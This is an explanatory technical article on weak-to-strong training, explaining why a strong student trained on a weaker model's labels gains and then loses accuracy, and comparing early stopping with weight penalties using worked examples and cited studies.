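# Regularizers that reduce weak-to-strong sensitivity to training length

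## Training on a weaker model's labels, and why the stopping point matters

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable model on labels produced by a less capable one. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training that fits a pretrained model to one task, and a label is the answer the model is trained to give for an input. This setup stands in for a harder problem, in which people must supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) replaced the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one, which lets researchers measure the problem now.

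A large model trained on a smaller model's labels usually ends up more accurate than the smaller model. With longer training, though, it often loses part of that advantage because it also learns the smaller model's mistakes. With true labels, one could stop training when accuracy peaks, but the setup assumes that nobody has them. Regularizers, which limit how closely a model fits its labels, might make the stopping point matter less.

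### The three models and the gap between them

A weak-to-strong experiment needs three trained models. Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for half of a dataset. Its predictions for the other half are the weak labels. They then train a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they train a separate copy of the larger model on true labels to show what it can do with good supervision.

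The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}{A_{\text{true labels}} - A_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on test inputs with true labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% right and the strong model trained on true labels gets 90%. A student at 80% has a PGR of 10/20 = 0.5. If more training takes the student down to 74%, PGR falls to 0.2, and a student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0. The denominator deserves a look whenever someone reports a PGR. With a gap of 20 points, one point of accuracy is worth 0.05; with a gap of 4 points it is worth 0.25, so noise in the accuracies can swing the score a good deal.

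The research group EleutherAI repeated this setup with open models, using a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B. It computed PGR from ROC AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) instead of accuracy. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on a dataset of chat preferences. Their hand-tuned versions of earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23 at best, and AI agents found methods that reached 0.97.

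Training length also differs between settings. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) on 22 language classification tasks, five on chess puzzles and one on reward modeling (predicting which of two chatbot answers a person prefers). They stopped early only on the language tasks. Because of these differences, "final" student means something somewhat different in each setting.

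### What one weak label does to the student

A classifier with two classes computes a number $z$, the logit, and turns it into a probability for class 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities. Weak labels come in two forms. A hard label is a class, 0 or 1. A soft label is the supervisor's own probability $q$ for class 1, and this is what Burns and colleagues used for the language tasks. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, compares $p$ with $q$:

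$$L = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Training changes the weights so as to lower $L$, and the derivative of $L$ with respect to the logit gives the direction and strength of the push. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying them leaves something very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - q$$

If an input's true class is 0 and the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.3, the student's answer is right. Suppose the supervisor is confidently wrong, with a weak label that gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. The derivative is then 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit and moves the student toward the wrong answer.

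If the logit were a free parameter with a step size of 0.5, the student's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.37, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.54, and the answer would flip on the fourth step. The gradient would then keep shrinking and vanish at 0.9, where $p = q$. That value is the fixed point of the loss for this input, the prediction at which further training no longer changes the student. A hard label of 1 would be worse, because the derivative would start at −0.7 and no finite logit would bring it to zero.

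In a real network, the logit depends on weights that all inputs share, so an update from one example changes the predictions on many others. If the supervisor is right about most inputs that resemble this one, their updates counteract the update from the wrong label, and the student's prediction can stay near 0.3 for a while.

### Memorization and imitation

People tend to call any loss of accuracy from overlong training "overfitting". The word covers two processes that behave quite differently here.

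Memorization means fitting wrong labels on particular training examples. If someone flips 5% of the labels in a set of 10,000 film reviews at random, nothing about a flipped review marks it as flipped, so the student can reproduce those 500 labels only by learning something specific to each review. This takes time, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a standard textbook, notes that networks can fit arbitrary or random labels only after many iterations.

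Imitation means learning errors that follow a pattern. Suppose instead that the 500 wrong labels all come from the supervisor reading sarcastic praise literally. The student can learn this error without seeing any review twice, because new sarcastic reviews with the same kind of wrong label keep arriving during the first pass through the data. It then repeats the error on reviews it has never seen, which lowers test accuracy. Burns and colleagues make this argument and report that, where student and supervisor differ greatly in size, accuracy on reward modeling can start dropping well before the end of one epoch. They add that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

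*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a theoretical model of regression in which the student trains on the entire distribution of inputs instead of a sample, so there are no particular examples to memorize. The supervisor's prediction splits into components, and by time $t$ the student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$ of component $i$, where $\psi_i$ is that component's learning speed. With speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the fast component and 5% of the slow one at $t = 5$, and over 99% of both at $t = 500$.

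In this model, stopping early helps when the true pattern is mostly in fast components and the supervisor's errors are mostly in slow ones. A student that trains indefinitely learns every component and ends with exactly its supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette also find that the best stopping time depends on the task, and that a task with several components can require conflicting stopping times. Their error formulas, for squared loss in a simple two-layer network, rely on an approximation that they assume and check numerically. The result for indefinite training doesn't need that assumption, because the learned fraction of every component tends to 1.

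Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small image-style networks on artificial data that mixes meaningful signals with noise. They found that a student that fits all its weak labels, including the wrong ones, can have either low or high test error, depending on how much data it has. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping, greater capacity and stronger regularization as possible explanations for students that beat their supervisors, and analyses a student that trains to convergence.

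Oh and colleagues also give an unproven intuition for why a student that has learned the right rule may later lose it. Suppose the student gives class 1 a probability of 0.05 on inputs whose true class is 0. The derivative $p - q$ is then only 0.05 for a correct hard label but −0.95 for a wrong one, which is nineteen times as large. When the student was still at 0.5, the two derivatives were equal in size. If the mislabelled inputs look like the others, the derivatives can balance and the student stays right. If some feature sets the mislabelled inputs apart, the large derivatives all act on that feature, with little to offset them.

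### Choosing a checkpoint with and without true labels

In ordinary early stopping, the developer holds back some labelled examples as a validation set, measures the model's error on them after each epoch, and stops training once the error stops falling. In weak-to-strong training, how well this works depends on whether the validation labels come from the weak model or from a more reliable source.

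Ground-truth stopping keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the student) with the best accuracy on true labels. It is possible only in experiments, and Burns and colleagues use the word "cheats" to describe it. It also tends to overstate the student's real accuracy a little, because it selects the best of many noisy measurements. Weak-label stopping keeps the checkpoint whose predictions best match held-out weak labels. Burns and colleagues used it for their language tasks, and EleutherAI sets aside a separate split of supervisor predictions for it.

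Weak-label stopping can pick the worse of two checkpoints, because agreement with the supervisor rises whenever the student adopts one of its errors. Suppose the supervisor labels 70 of 100 held-out inputs correctly, and the task has two classes, so the student agrees with the supervisor whenever both are wrong. An early checkpoint is right on 66 of the 70 inputs the supervisor labels correctly and 14 of the 30 it mislabels, so its accuracy is 80% and its agreement is 66 + 16 = 82%. A later checkpoint of the same student is right on 68 of the 70 but only 6 of the 30, so its accuracy is 74% and its agreement is 68 + 24 = 92%. Weak-label stopping picks the later checkpoint, which lowers PGR from 0.5 to 0.2 if the strong ceiling is 90%.

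Random errors would not cause this trouble. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, studied stopping on validation labels that contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. If a fraction $\eta$ of two-class labels flips at random, a model with true error $R$ has an expected measured error of

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2\eta)R + \eta$$

With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the two checkpoints above would show measured errors of 38% and 40.4%, and the better one would still be selected. The noise shrinks the difference but preserves the order as long as $\eta$ is below one half. Toner and Storkey prove that only such uniform random noise guarantees the right choice for every set of models and every dataset.

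Toner and Storkey's experimental results were better than their theory suggested. Across ten artificially corrupted image datasets and six losses, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, within the uncertainty, in 93% of cases, including cases with uneven noise. It failed once the noise was heavy enough that a wrong label became the most likely label for an input. Toner and Storkey did not study weak supervisors, but stopping on a weak supervisor's labels may fail for the same reason. A trained supervisor gives the same label each time it is given the same input, so wherever it errs, the wrong label is the most likely one. Stopping on weak labels does seem to hurt performance. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found PGR about 10 percentage points higher with ground-truth stopping than with weak-label stopping.

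### Reading an accuracy curve

Judging whether a loss addresses this problem requires four measurements of the student's accuracy on true labels during training: its peak, when the peak occurs, how far accuracy falls from the peak by the end of the run, and its level after very long training. The invented numbers below continue the example of a supervisor with 70% accuracy.

| Training loss | Peak accuracy | Step of the peak | Fall by step 5,000 | Level after very long training |
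|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 80% | 1,000 | 6 points | 70% |
| Loss A | 80% | 4,000 | 1 point | 70% |
| Loss B | 80% | 4,000 | none | 80% |
| Loss C | 75% | 4,000 | none | 75% |

Loss B replaces early stopping because it removes the decline in accuracy without lowering the peak. Loss A only delays the decline, since the peak comes later and the final accuracy is unchanged. Plain cross-entropy at a quarter of the learning rate would produce much the same curve as loss A. At step 5,000, losses A and B are one point apart, which many experiments could not distinguish from noise, so a short run that ends near its peak is weak evidence that a loss prevents the decline. Loss C also has a flat curve, but its accuracy is five points lower, and a developer with even a mediocre stopping rule might do better with plain cross-entropy.

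The running example's student prediction of 0.3 and weak label of 0.9 could equally well occur on an input whose true class is 1. The derivative would again be −0.6, but it would be exactly the correction the student needs. A loss that depends only on these two numbers treats both inputs the same way, so whatever protects the student from the supervisor's error on one input also preserves the student's own error on the other. The test should therefore include the height of the peak.

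The level after very long training is the hardest of the four to measure, but the fixed point gives some idea of it without a training run. In the running example, the fixed point for plain cross-entropy is 0.9, which is above 0.5, so the student eventually gets this input wrong. Scaling the derivative down by a constant changes only how soon the student reaches the fixed point. For the student to keep the right answer indefinitely, the loss must either have a single fixed point below 0.5, or have several and leave the student near one that is below 0.5.

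## How accuracy rises and then falls during training

The evidence that students' accuracy peaks and then declines starts with Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. Their supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family, a series of pretrained models that share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest, so the team could compare students slightly stronger than their supervisors with students that were far stronger. They also tracked each student's accuracy on true labels during training.

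### Peaks and final checkpoints in the OpenAI experiments

On reward modeling, the early decline appeared only when the gap between student and supervisor was large. When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose until the end of the single epoch. Burns and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall on some of the language tasks.

To measure the decline, they compared ground-truth stopping with the alternatives. The figures below are approximate gains in PGR for plain training on weak labels.

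| Setting | Ground-truth stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | Final checkpoint | 5 points |
| Language tasks | Final checkpoint | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps only | Weak-label stopping | 15 points |

On the language tasks, weak-label stopping recovers only about 5 of the 15 points that separate the final checkpoint from the best one. On reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, so the 5 points from a perfect stopping rule would have raised their score by around half. Burns and colleagues also found that this gain adds to the gain from extra fine-tuning on the text of the reward-modeling data without preference labels.

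They also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher, so the students must have shared some of their supervisors' errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 82% of the time, the two make the same mistake on at least 12% of inputs. Some of these shared mistakes may come from inputs that are hard for both models rather than from imitation.

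Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This is compatible with the finding that accuracy falls most where the gap is large. For example, a large student's accuracy might peak at 84% and fall to 80%, but it would still make fewer errors than a small student whose accuracy climbs steadily to 76%.

### More epochs on the same 4,000 pairs

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied training length directly. They used CAI-Harmless, a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which one answer is preferred for being harmless. They drew three random subsets of about 4,000 pairs: one for training models on true labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. In the Pythia family of open language models, the 70-million-parameter model supervised students with 160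 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 family, GPT-2-Base supervised GPT-2-Medium, GPT-2-Large and GPT-2-XL.

Yao and colleagues normally trained for one epoch, or about 125 updates at their batch size of 32, to avoid overfitting. When they trained for more epochs, the students' accuracy fell in both families. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 student, dropped below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%, so its PGR is negative if the strong ceiling is above that.

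They connect this decline to a bound on the student's error. Let $E_w$ and $E_s$ be the errors of supervisor and student, and let $D$ be the disagreement between the two models. All three are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For some constant $C$,

$$E_w - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_s \;\le\; E_w + C\sqrt{D}$$

Training on weak labels lowers $D$, at least on the training examples. If $D$ also falls on new inputs, the bound limits the student's error to a narrower range above and below the supervisor's. A student can beat its supervisor by a wide margin only if it keeps disagreeing with it, and the training loss penalizes that disagreement.

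The bound allows a student to end up worse than its supervisor, but imitation alone can't explain why GPT-2-XL did. A perfect copy of GPT-2-Base would have scored 90.95%. To score lower on a two-class task, a student must disagree with its supervisor on some test inputs and be wrong in most of those cases, so it must make errors that the supervisor does not. Yao and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-2-XL's capacity to overfit the weak labels. Memorization is a plausible mechanism, since the student trained repeatedly on the same 4,000 pairs.

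GPT-2-Base was already right on about 91% of pairs and Pythia-70M on 92.45%, so even a perfect student could gain only 9 points over the first and 7.5 over the second. With 4,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 91% has a standard error of almost half a point from sampling alone. The direction of the change, which is the same in both model families, is therefore more informative than any small difference between two students.

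Longer training improved the students' calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. As accuracy fell, calibration error also fell towards the supervisors' low values, 0.049 for Pythia-70M and 0.042 for GPT-2-Base. A developer who judged the students by calibration would have had a reason to keep training.

Overfitting to weak labels also occurs outside classification. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports significant overfitting in three series of language models on two mathematical benchmarks. According to the paper, simply removing questions with wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which weakens the student on hard ones.

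### Why correct labels dominate first and wrong labels later

The student learns the right answers from the weak labels and then loses some of those answers, even though the labels stay the same throughout training. This happens because the derivative changes as the student becomes more confident.

Suppose 100 training examples share a useful feature, and 80 have correct hard labels while 20 have wrong ones. If the student has so far learned only that feature, it gives the true class the same probability $p$ on all 100. Each correct label then pushes the logit towards the true class with strength $1-p$, and each wrong label pushes it away with strength $p$.

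| Probability of the true class | Total push from 80 correct labels | Total push from 20 wrong labels | One wrong label relative to one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 | 9 |

At the start, the 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 wrong ones, so the student moves towards the true class on every example, including the 20 mislabeled ones. When the student gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the total gradients from the correct and wrong labels cancel. If the inputs contained only the shared feature, training would settle there, with the student right on all 100 examples.

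Real inputs also have features that no other example shares. A mislabelled example pushes on its own features with a strength of 0.8, and no other example opposes it. A correctly labelled example pushes on its own features with a strength of only 0.2. Training therefore continues by fitting each example separately, and the student's predictions change fastest on the mislabelled ones. Eventually the individual features of these examples outweigh the shared feature, and the student reproduces the wrong labels.

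In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-34, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They had flipped 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs, but it later memorized the wrong labels.

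They also proved that the same thing happens in a linear classifier. In their model, each input is a point in $p$ dimensions (here $p$ is the number of features, not a probability). Inputs of one class scatter around a point $\mathbf{v}$ at distance 1 from the origin, and inputs of the other class around $-\mathbf{v}$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every dimension. The best classifier uses only the input's component along $\mathbf{v}$. With probability $\Delta$, a coin flip replaces each label. Half of the coin flips are right, so a fraction $\Delta/2$ of the labels is wrong. Gradient descent then trains the classifier on $n$ examples with cross-entropy loss.

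The theorem has three conditions:

- $\sigma$ must lie below a threshold that depends on $\Delta$.
- The ratio $p/n$ must lie between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1. With 10,000 examples and 20% wrong labels, this means between 8,000 and 10,000 features.
- The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ and $p$ grow together.

Under these conditions, every update points partly along $\mathbf{v}$ (with a cosine of at least 1/6) until a time $T$ that is at least some constant divided by the step size. By time $T$, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled training examples, measured against their true labels, has risen from about 50% to over 99.99%. During the same period, the derivatives shrink on correctly labelled examples and grow on mislabelled ones. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones.

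The high dimension makes that outcome possible. The noise in any one dimension is small, but over thousands of dimensions it adds up to far more than the distance of 2 between the class centres, so each example has something like its own direction. When $p/n$ is above $1-\Delta/2$, there are enough directions for a flat boundary to separate the examples by their noisy labels, and gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually finds such a boundary.

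The theorem has two limits that matter for weak-to-strong training. First, Liu and colleagues assume that the wrong labels fall at random. A weak supervisor's errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of input, and if 80 of 100 similar examples have wrong labels, the same arithmetic pushes the student towards the wrong answer from the first step. The regularizer they built on the theorem also depends on the student starting in the right direction. Second, the last part of the theorem establishes that the classifier will memorize the training labels, but not how much its accuracy on new inputs suffers.

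### One student, three amounts of data

Oh and colleagues studied that question with a weak supervisor whose errors have a clear cause. Each of their artificial inputs has two patches with signals that indicate the class and one patch with noise. Some signals are easy and some are hard. The supervisor is a linear network, so it can't use the hard signals, which appear with both a plus and a minus sign within the same class and cancel out. It therefore does no better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals.

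In the simulations, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had one easy and one hard signal, and 30% had only hard signals. Guessing on the last 30% should lower accuracy by 15 points, and the trained supervisor scored 0.851. The student is a two-layer network that can represent the correct rule perfectly. Although its supervisor can't learn the hard signals, the student can learn them from the mixed inputs, which the supervisor labels correctly using the easy signal.

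Oh and colleagues trained this student on three amounts of weakly labelled data:

| Training examples | Epochs | Agreement with the weak labels | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2,000 | Reaches 100% | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | Initially rises faster than accuracy on new inputs | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | At first close to the supervisor's accuracy, then rises | Nearly perfect early on, then falls |

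The runs with 75 and 2,000 examples illustrate a theorem about scarce data, where the student fits its labels mostly by memorizing noise patches. The theorem covers training until the loss is as low as one likes, and its guarantees hold at every later step up to a very distant limit. Which guarantee applies depends on the quantity

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\lVert\nu\rVert^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weakly labelled examples, $p_b$ the share of mixed inputs, $\lVert\nu\rVert$ the strength of the hard signals, $\sigma_p$ the noise level and $d$ the dimension of a patch. Above one constant, the student fits the wrong labels and still has a low error on new inputs, which researchers call benign or harmless overfitting. Below another constant, the overfitting is harmful, and the error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals. The simulation settings give values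 of about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these values can't locate the boundary, but the two outcomes differ in the predicted direction.

The run with 20,000 examples is in a different regime, where the student learns the signals before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues proved that in this regime there is an early step at which the student predicts the true class of every training example, contradicting every wrong label it was given. At that step, its error on new inputs is close to zero. In the simulation, its agreement with the weak labels at that step about equaled the supervisor's accuracy, because a student that is always right agrees with the weak labels only when they are correct.

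The proof does not extend past that early step. In their experiments, Oh and colleagues observed that accuracy often fell later in training, then levelled off near or below the supervisor's accuracy. Their explanation, the imbalance between derivatives described earlier, is an unproven intuition.

Counting patches shows how accuracy could rise and then fall. Among 100 inputs, the 30 mixed ones contribute 30 hard signals, nearly all with correct labels. The 30 inputs with only hard signals contribute 60, half of them with wrong labels. In total, about 60 hard signals have correct labels and 30 have wrong ones, so the student learns the hard signals at first. But the mixed inputs also contain an easy signal, which soon makes the student almost certain about those inputs, and their derivatives shrink. That leaves 30 hard signals with correct labels and 30 with wrong ones, and the wrong ones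 have the larger derivatives. The student can then gradually unlearn the hard signals until it is guessing on the same inputs as its supervisor.

Oh and colleagues argue that with 2,000 examples, memorizing noise spreads the learning more evenly across examples, so the correctly labelled majority continues to outweigh the mislabelled examples. Training on ten times more data therefore led to a much higher peak accuracy but a lower final accuracy.

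They looked for the same pattern in a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They dimmed six of the ten digits to create hard signals, added noise around the edges, and trained every student for 300 epochs. The student finished 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 examples, but 2.4 points above it with 1,000, 2.0 with 1,500, 0.8 with 2,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. This fits the expected rise and fall in the student's advantage as the amount of data grows. However, each result comes from only five runs, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs, so the evidence that the advantage shrinks at larger sizes is weak.

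### Students that fit every label and stay accurate

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives a second case in which indefinite training does no harm. The student is a linear model with more features than examples. It fits every weak label exactly with the smallest weights that can do so, which is the solution gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. The supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. The student also guesses at random if it has too few weak labels, but its error tends to zero if it has enough.

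Wu and Sahai's student has the capacity to copy its supervisor perfectly, but having a finite number of labels helps protect it from doing so. With unlimited data, fitting every label would mean copying the supervisor everywhere. Fitting a finite set of labels determines the student's answers only on the training examples, and its answers on other inputs depend on how it fitted them. Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features that vary strongly in a few directions, with the true class depending on one of them. Under that assumption, small weights favour the true rule.

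The most recent evidence comes from ordinary image classifiers. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks for 1,500 epochs on 2,800 cat and 2,800 dog images with correct labels and 1,400 automobile images with random labels, and tested them on new cat and dog images. In small and shallow networks, test accuracy showed the familiar decline late in training. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy after they had fitted all the random labels, and lost little or no accuracy afterwards.

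Automobiles look so unlike cats and dogs that a network might be able to memorize them without affecting anything else, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with randomly labelled cats and dogs. They found the same qualitative pattern. It also held with cross-entropy loss and common training techniques such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

They explain how this is possible using a simpler model, a kernel method. It classifies a new input by its similarity to each training example. In high dimensions, the similarity function splits into two parts. A linear part, with strength $\mu_1^2$, learns the rule that the examples share. The rest, with strength $\mu_\star^2$, acts almost entirely on single examples, so it can fit a random label with little effect on other inputs.

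The ratio $b = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ determines whether early stopping helps. For some kernels, the test error falls to a minimum at a finite time and then rises, while for others it keeps falling until the kernel has fitted every label, although a different kernel would have done better. At the boundary between these groups, the fully trained predictor has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

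The formulas also suggest why complete fitting can be harmless. If training continues indefinitely, the predictor learns a fraction $s/(s+b)$ of a component of strength $s$ in the shared rule, the same shrinkage that a penalty of size $b$ on the weights would produce. With $b = 1$, it learns 91% of a component of strength 10 but only 9% of one of strength 0.1. The kernel thus has a built-in form of regularization that persists however long training lasts. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks might acquire a similar property during training.

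Their larger networks suffered less from long training, whereas Burns and colleagues found that accuracy declined when the gap between student and supervisor was large. The labels may explain part of the difference, since a network can only memorize random labels but can also learn to imitate a supervisor's systematic errors. A weaker supervisor also widens the gap and makes more errors for the student to learn, so Burns and colleagues' result doesn't isolate the effect of the student's size.

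## Penalties on the weights compared with stopping early

Like stopping early, adding a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss keeps the student's weights $w$ small, with $\mu$ setting the strength of the penalty. This method is ridge regression in linear models and essentially weight decay in neural networks. For linear regression, one can calculate exactly how well either method substitutes for the other.

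### A true pattern and a systematic error

In linear regression with squared loss, the inputs vary along a set of uncorrelated directions, and the student learns each direction independently of the others. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the inputs along one direction (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix), and let $b$ be the weight that best fits the weak labels. If the training steps are very small, the student's weight follows what researchers call gradient flow:

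$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(b - w) - \mu w$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the weak labels, and the second pulls it back towards zero. By time $t$, a student that starts from zero has learned the share

$$\frac{w}{b} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda+\mu)t}\right)$$

Without a penalty, this share is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, as in the model of Oliveira and Paquette, and it tends to 1. With a penalty, it levels off at $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$, the fixed point where the two pulls cancel. Learning starts at the same speed $\lambda b$ in both cases, so the penalty does more than slow training, unlike a lower learning rate.

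Suppose the supervisor's predictions are the sum of the true pattern and a systematic error. The true pattern lies along a direction with $\lambda = 1$, and the error lies along a direction with $\lambda = 0.1$. If each has a mean square of 1, the supervisor's mean squared error is 1. A student that has learned a fraction $a$ of the true pattern and a fraction $e$ of the error has a mean squared error of $(1-a)^2 + e^2$.

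At $t = 3$, the unpenalized student has learned 95% of the true pattern and 26% of the error. With more training, it eventually learns both completely and is then no better than its supervisor. A student penalized with $\mu = 0.3$ levels off at 77% of the true pattern and 25% of the error, however long training lasts.

| Penalty $\mu$ | Lowest error during training | Time of the lowest error | Error after very long training |
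|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 2.1 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 2.4 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 3.0 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 4.5 | 0.258 |

The penalty of 0.3 removes most of the extra error from never stopping, but it raises the lowest error from 0.051 to 0.091. An unpenalized student that stops at any time between 1.2 and 4.1 has a lower error than the penalized student has in the end. A developer who knows roughly when to stop would therefore do better without the penalty.

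Someone also has to choose the penalty. After very long training, the error stays below 0.26 for penalties between about 0.1 and 1. Without a penalty, it stays below 0.26 for stopping times between about 0.7 and 7. Both ranges span a factor of ten, so in this example the penalty is no easier to set than the stopping time.

Both methods fail if the eigenvalues are swapped, so that the error is at $\lambda = 1$ and the true pattern at $\lambda = 0.1$. Stopping at $t = 3$ then gives a student with 95% of the error and 26% of the true pattern, and its mean squared error is 1.45. With the penalty of 0.3, the mean squared error is 1.15. Even the best stopping time and the best penalty only lower it to about 0.99, compared with 1 for the supervisor. Like early stopping, the penalty therefore helps only if the true pattern lies mostly in directions along which the inputs vary a lot.

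### How closely the two methods agree

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared gradient flow stopped at time $t$ with fully trained ridge regression at $\mu = 1/t$. No choice of $\mu$ makes the two methods agree in every direction, but this one brings them fairly close:

| $\lambda t$ | Share learned by stopping at $t$ | Share learned with $\mu = 1/t$ |
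|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |

The labels come from a linear rule plus random noise with the same variance on every label. In each direction, the expected squared error of the learned weights is the sum of two parts, one from the portion of the true rule that the student hasn't learned and one from the noise it has fit. Stopping early leaves no more of the rule unlearned than ridge does, because $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$, and it fits at most 1.2985 times as much noise. Squaring that factor shows that the expected error with early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error with ridge. This bound holds at every stopping time, for any inputs and any true weights.

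This bound doesn't limit how much worse ridge can do than stopping early, and the gap can be large when the labels contain little noise. At $\lambda t = 10$, ridge leaves 9% of the rule unlearned, while stopping early leaves 0.005%.

Bounding the error of early stopping relative to ridge from both sides requires averaging over possible true weights. Ali and colleagues assume that these weights are random, with equal variance in every direction. With the best stopping time and the best ridge penalty, the average error from stopping is then between 1 and 1.22 times the average error from ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors from the two methods differed by less than 0.4%.

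### The critical penalty

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, examined what happens when a developer uses both methods together. They found a critical penalty:

$$\mu^* = \frac{\tau^2}{n\sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $n$ the number of training examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true weights. Stopping early reduces the expected error if and only if the penalty is below $\mu^*$. Earlier work had identified $\mu^*$ as the best penalty for a model trained to convergence.

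The threshold follows from the way the error changes in each direction. Let $u$ be the fraction of the way to the fixed point that training still has to cover. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The expected error in that direction keeps falling as long as

$$u\,(\lambda + \mu^*) > \mu^* - \mu$$

If $\mu$ is at least $\mu^*$, the right side is zero or negative, so the condition holds throughout training. With a smaller penalty, $u$ eventually becomes too small and the error starts to rise. For very small steps, the turning point comes at

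$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda+\mu}\,\ln\frac{\lambda+\mu^*}{\mu^*-\mu}$$

With $\mu^* = 0.3$, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ has its turning point at $t = 1.5$ without a penalty and at $t = 3.0$ with $\mu = 0.27$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the times are 2.9 and 7.0. As $\mu$ approaches $\mu^*$, the turning point for every direction goes to infinity. A penalty that is too weak therefore delays the decline, and a strong enough one removes it.

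These results depend on several conditions:

- Training starts from zero weights, and no step is larger than $1/(\mu + \lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.
- The label noise has mean zero and the same variance for every input.
- The true weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and the error is an average over them.
- For stopping to help below $\mu^*$, it is enough that the learning rates add up to infinity, as a constant rate does. A rate that decays fast enough brings training to a halt by itself, and then stopping sooner may not help even without a penalty.

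Sonthalia and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with 40 examples and 100 features, where $\mu^*$ was about 0.306. The error fell and then rose with penalties of 0 and 0.061, but fell throughout training with penalties of 0.306 and 0.49. They also used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing the real labels with ones generated from made-up linear rules plus noise. With a penalty of half $\mu^*$, early stopping helped less than it did without a penalty, and with 1.5 times $\mu^*$, the error fell until the end of training.

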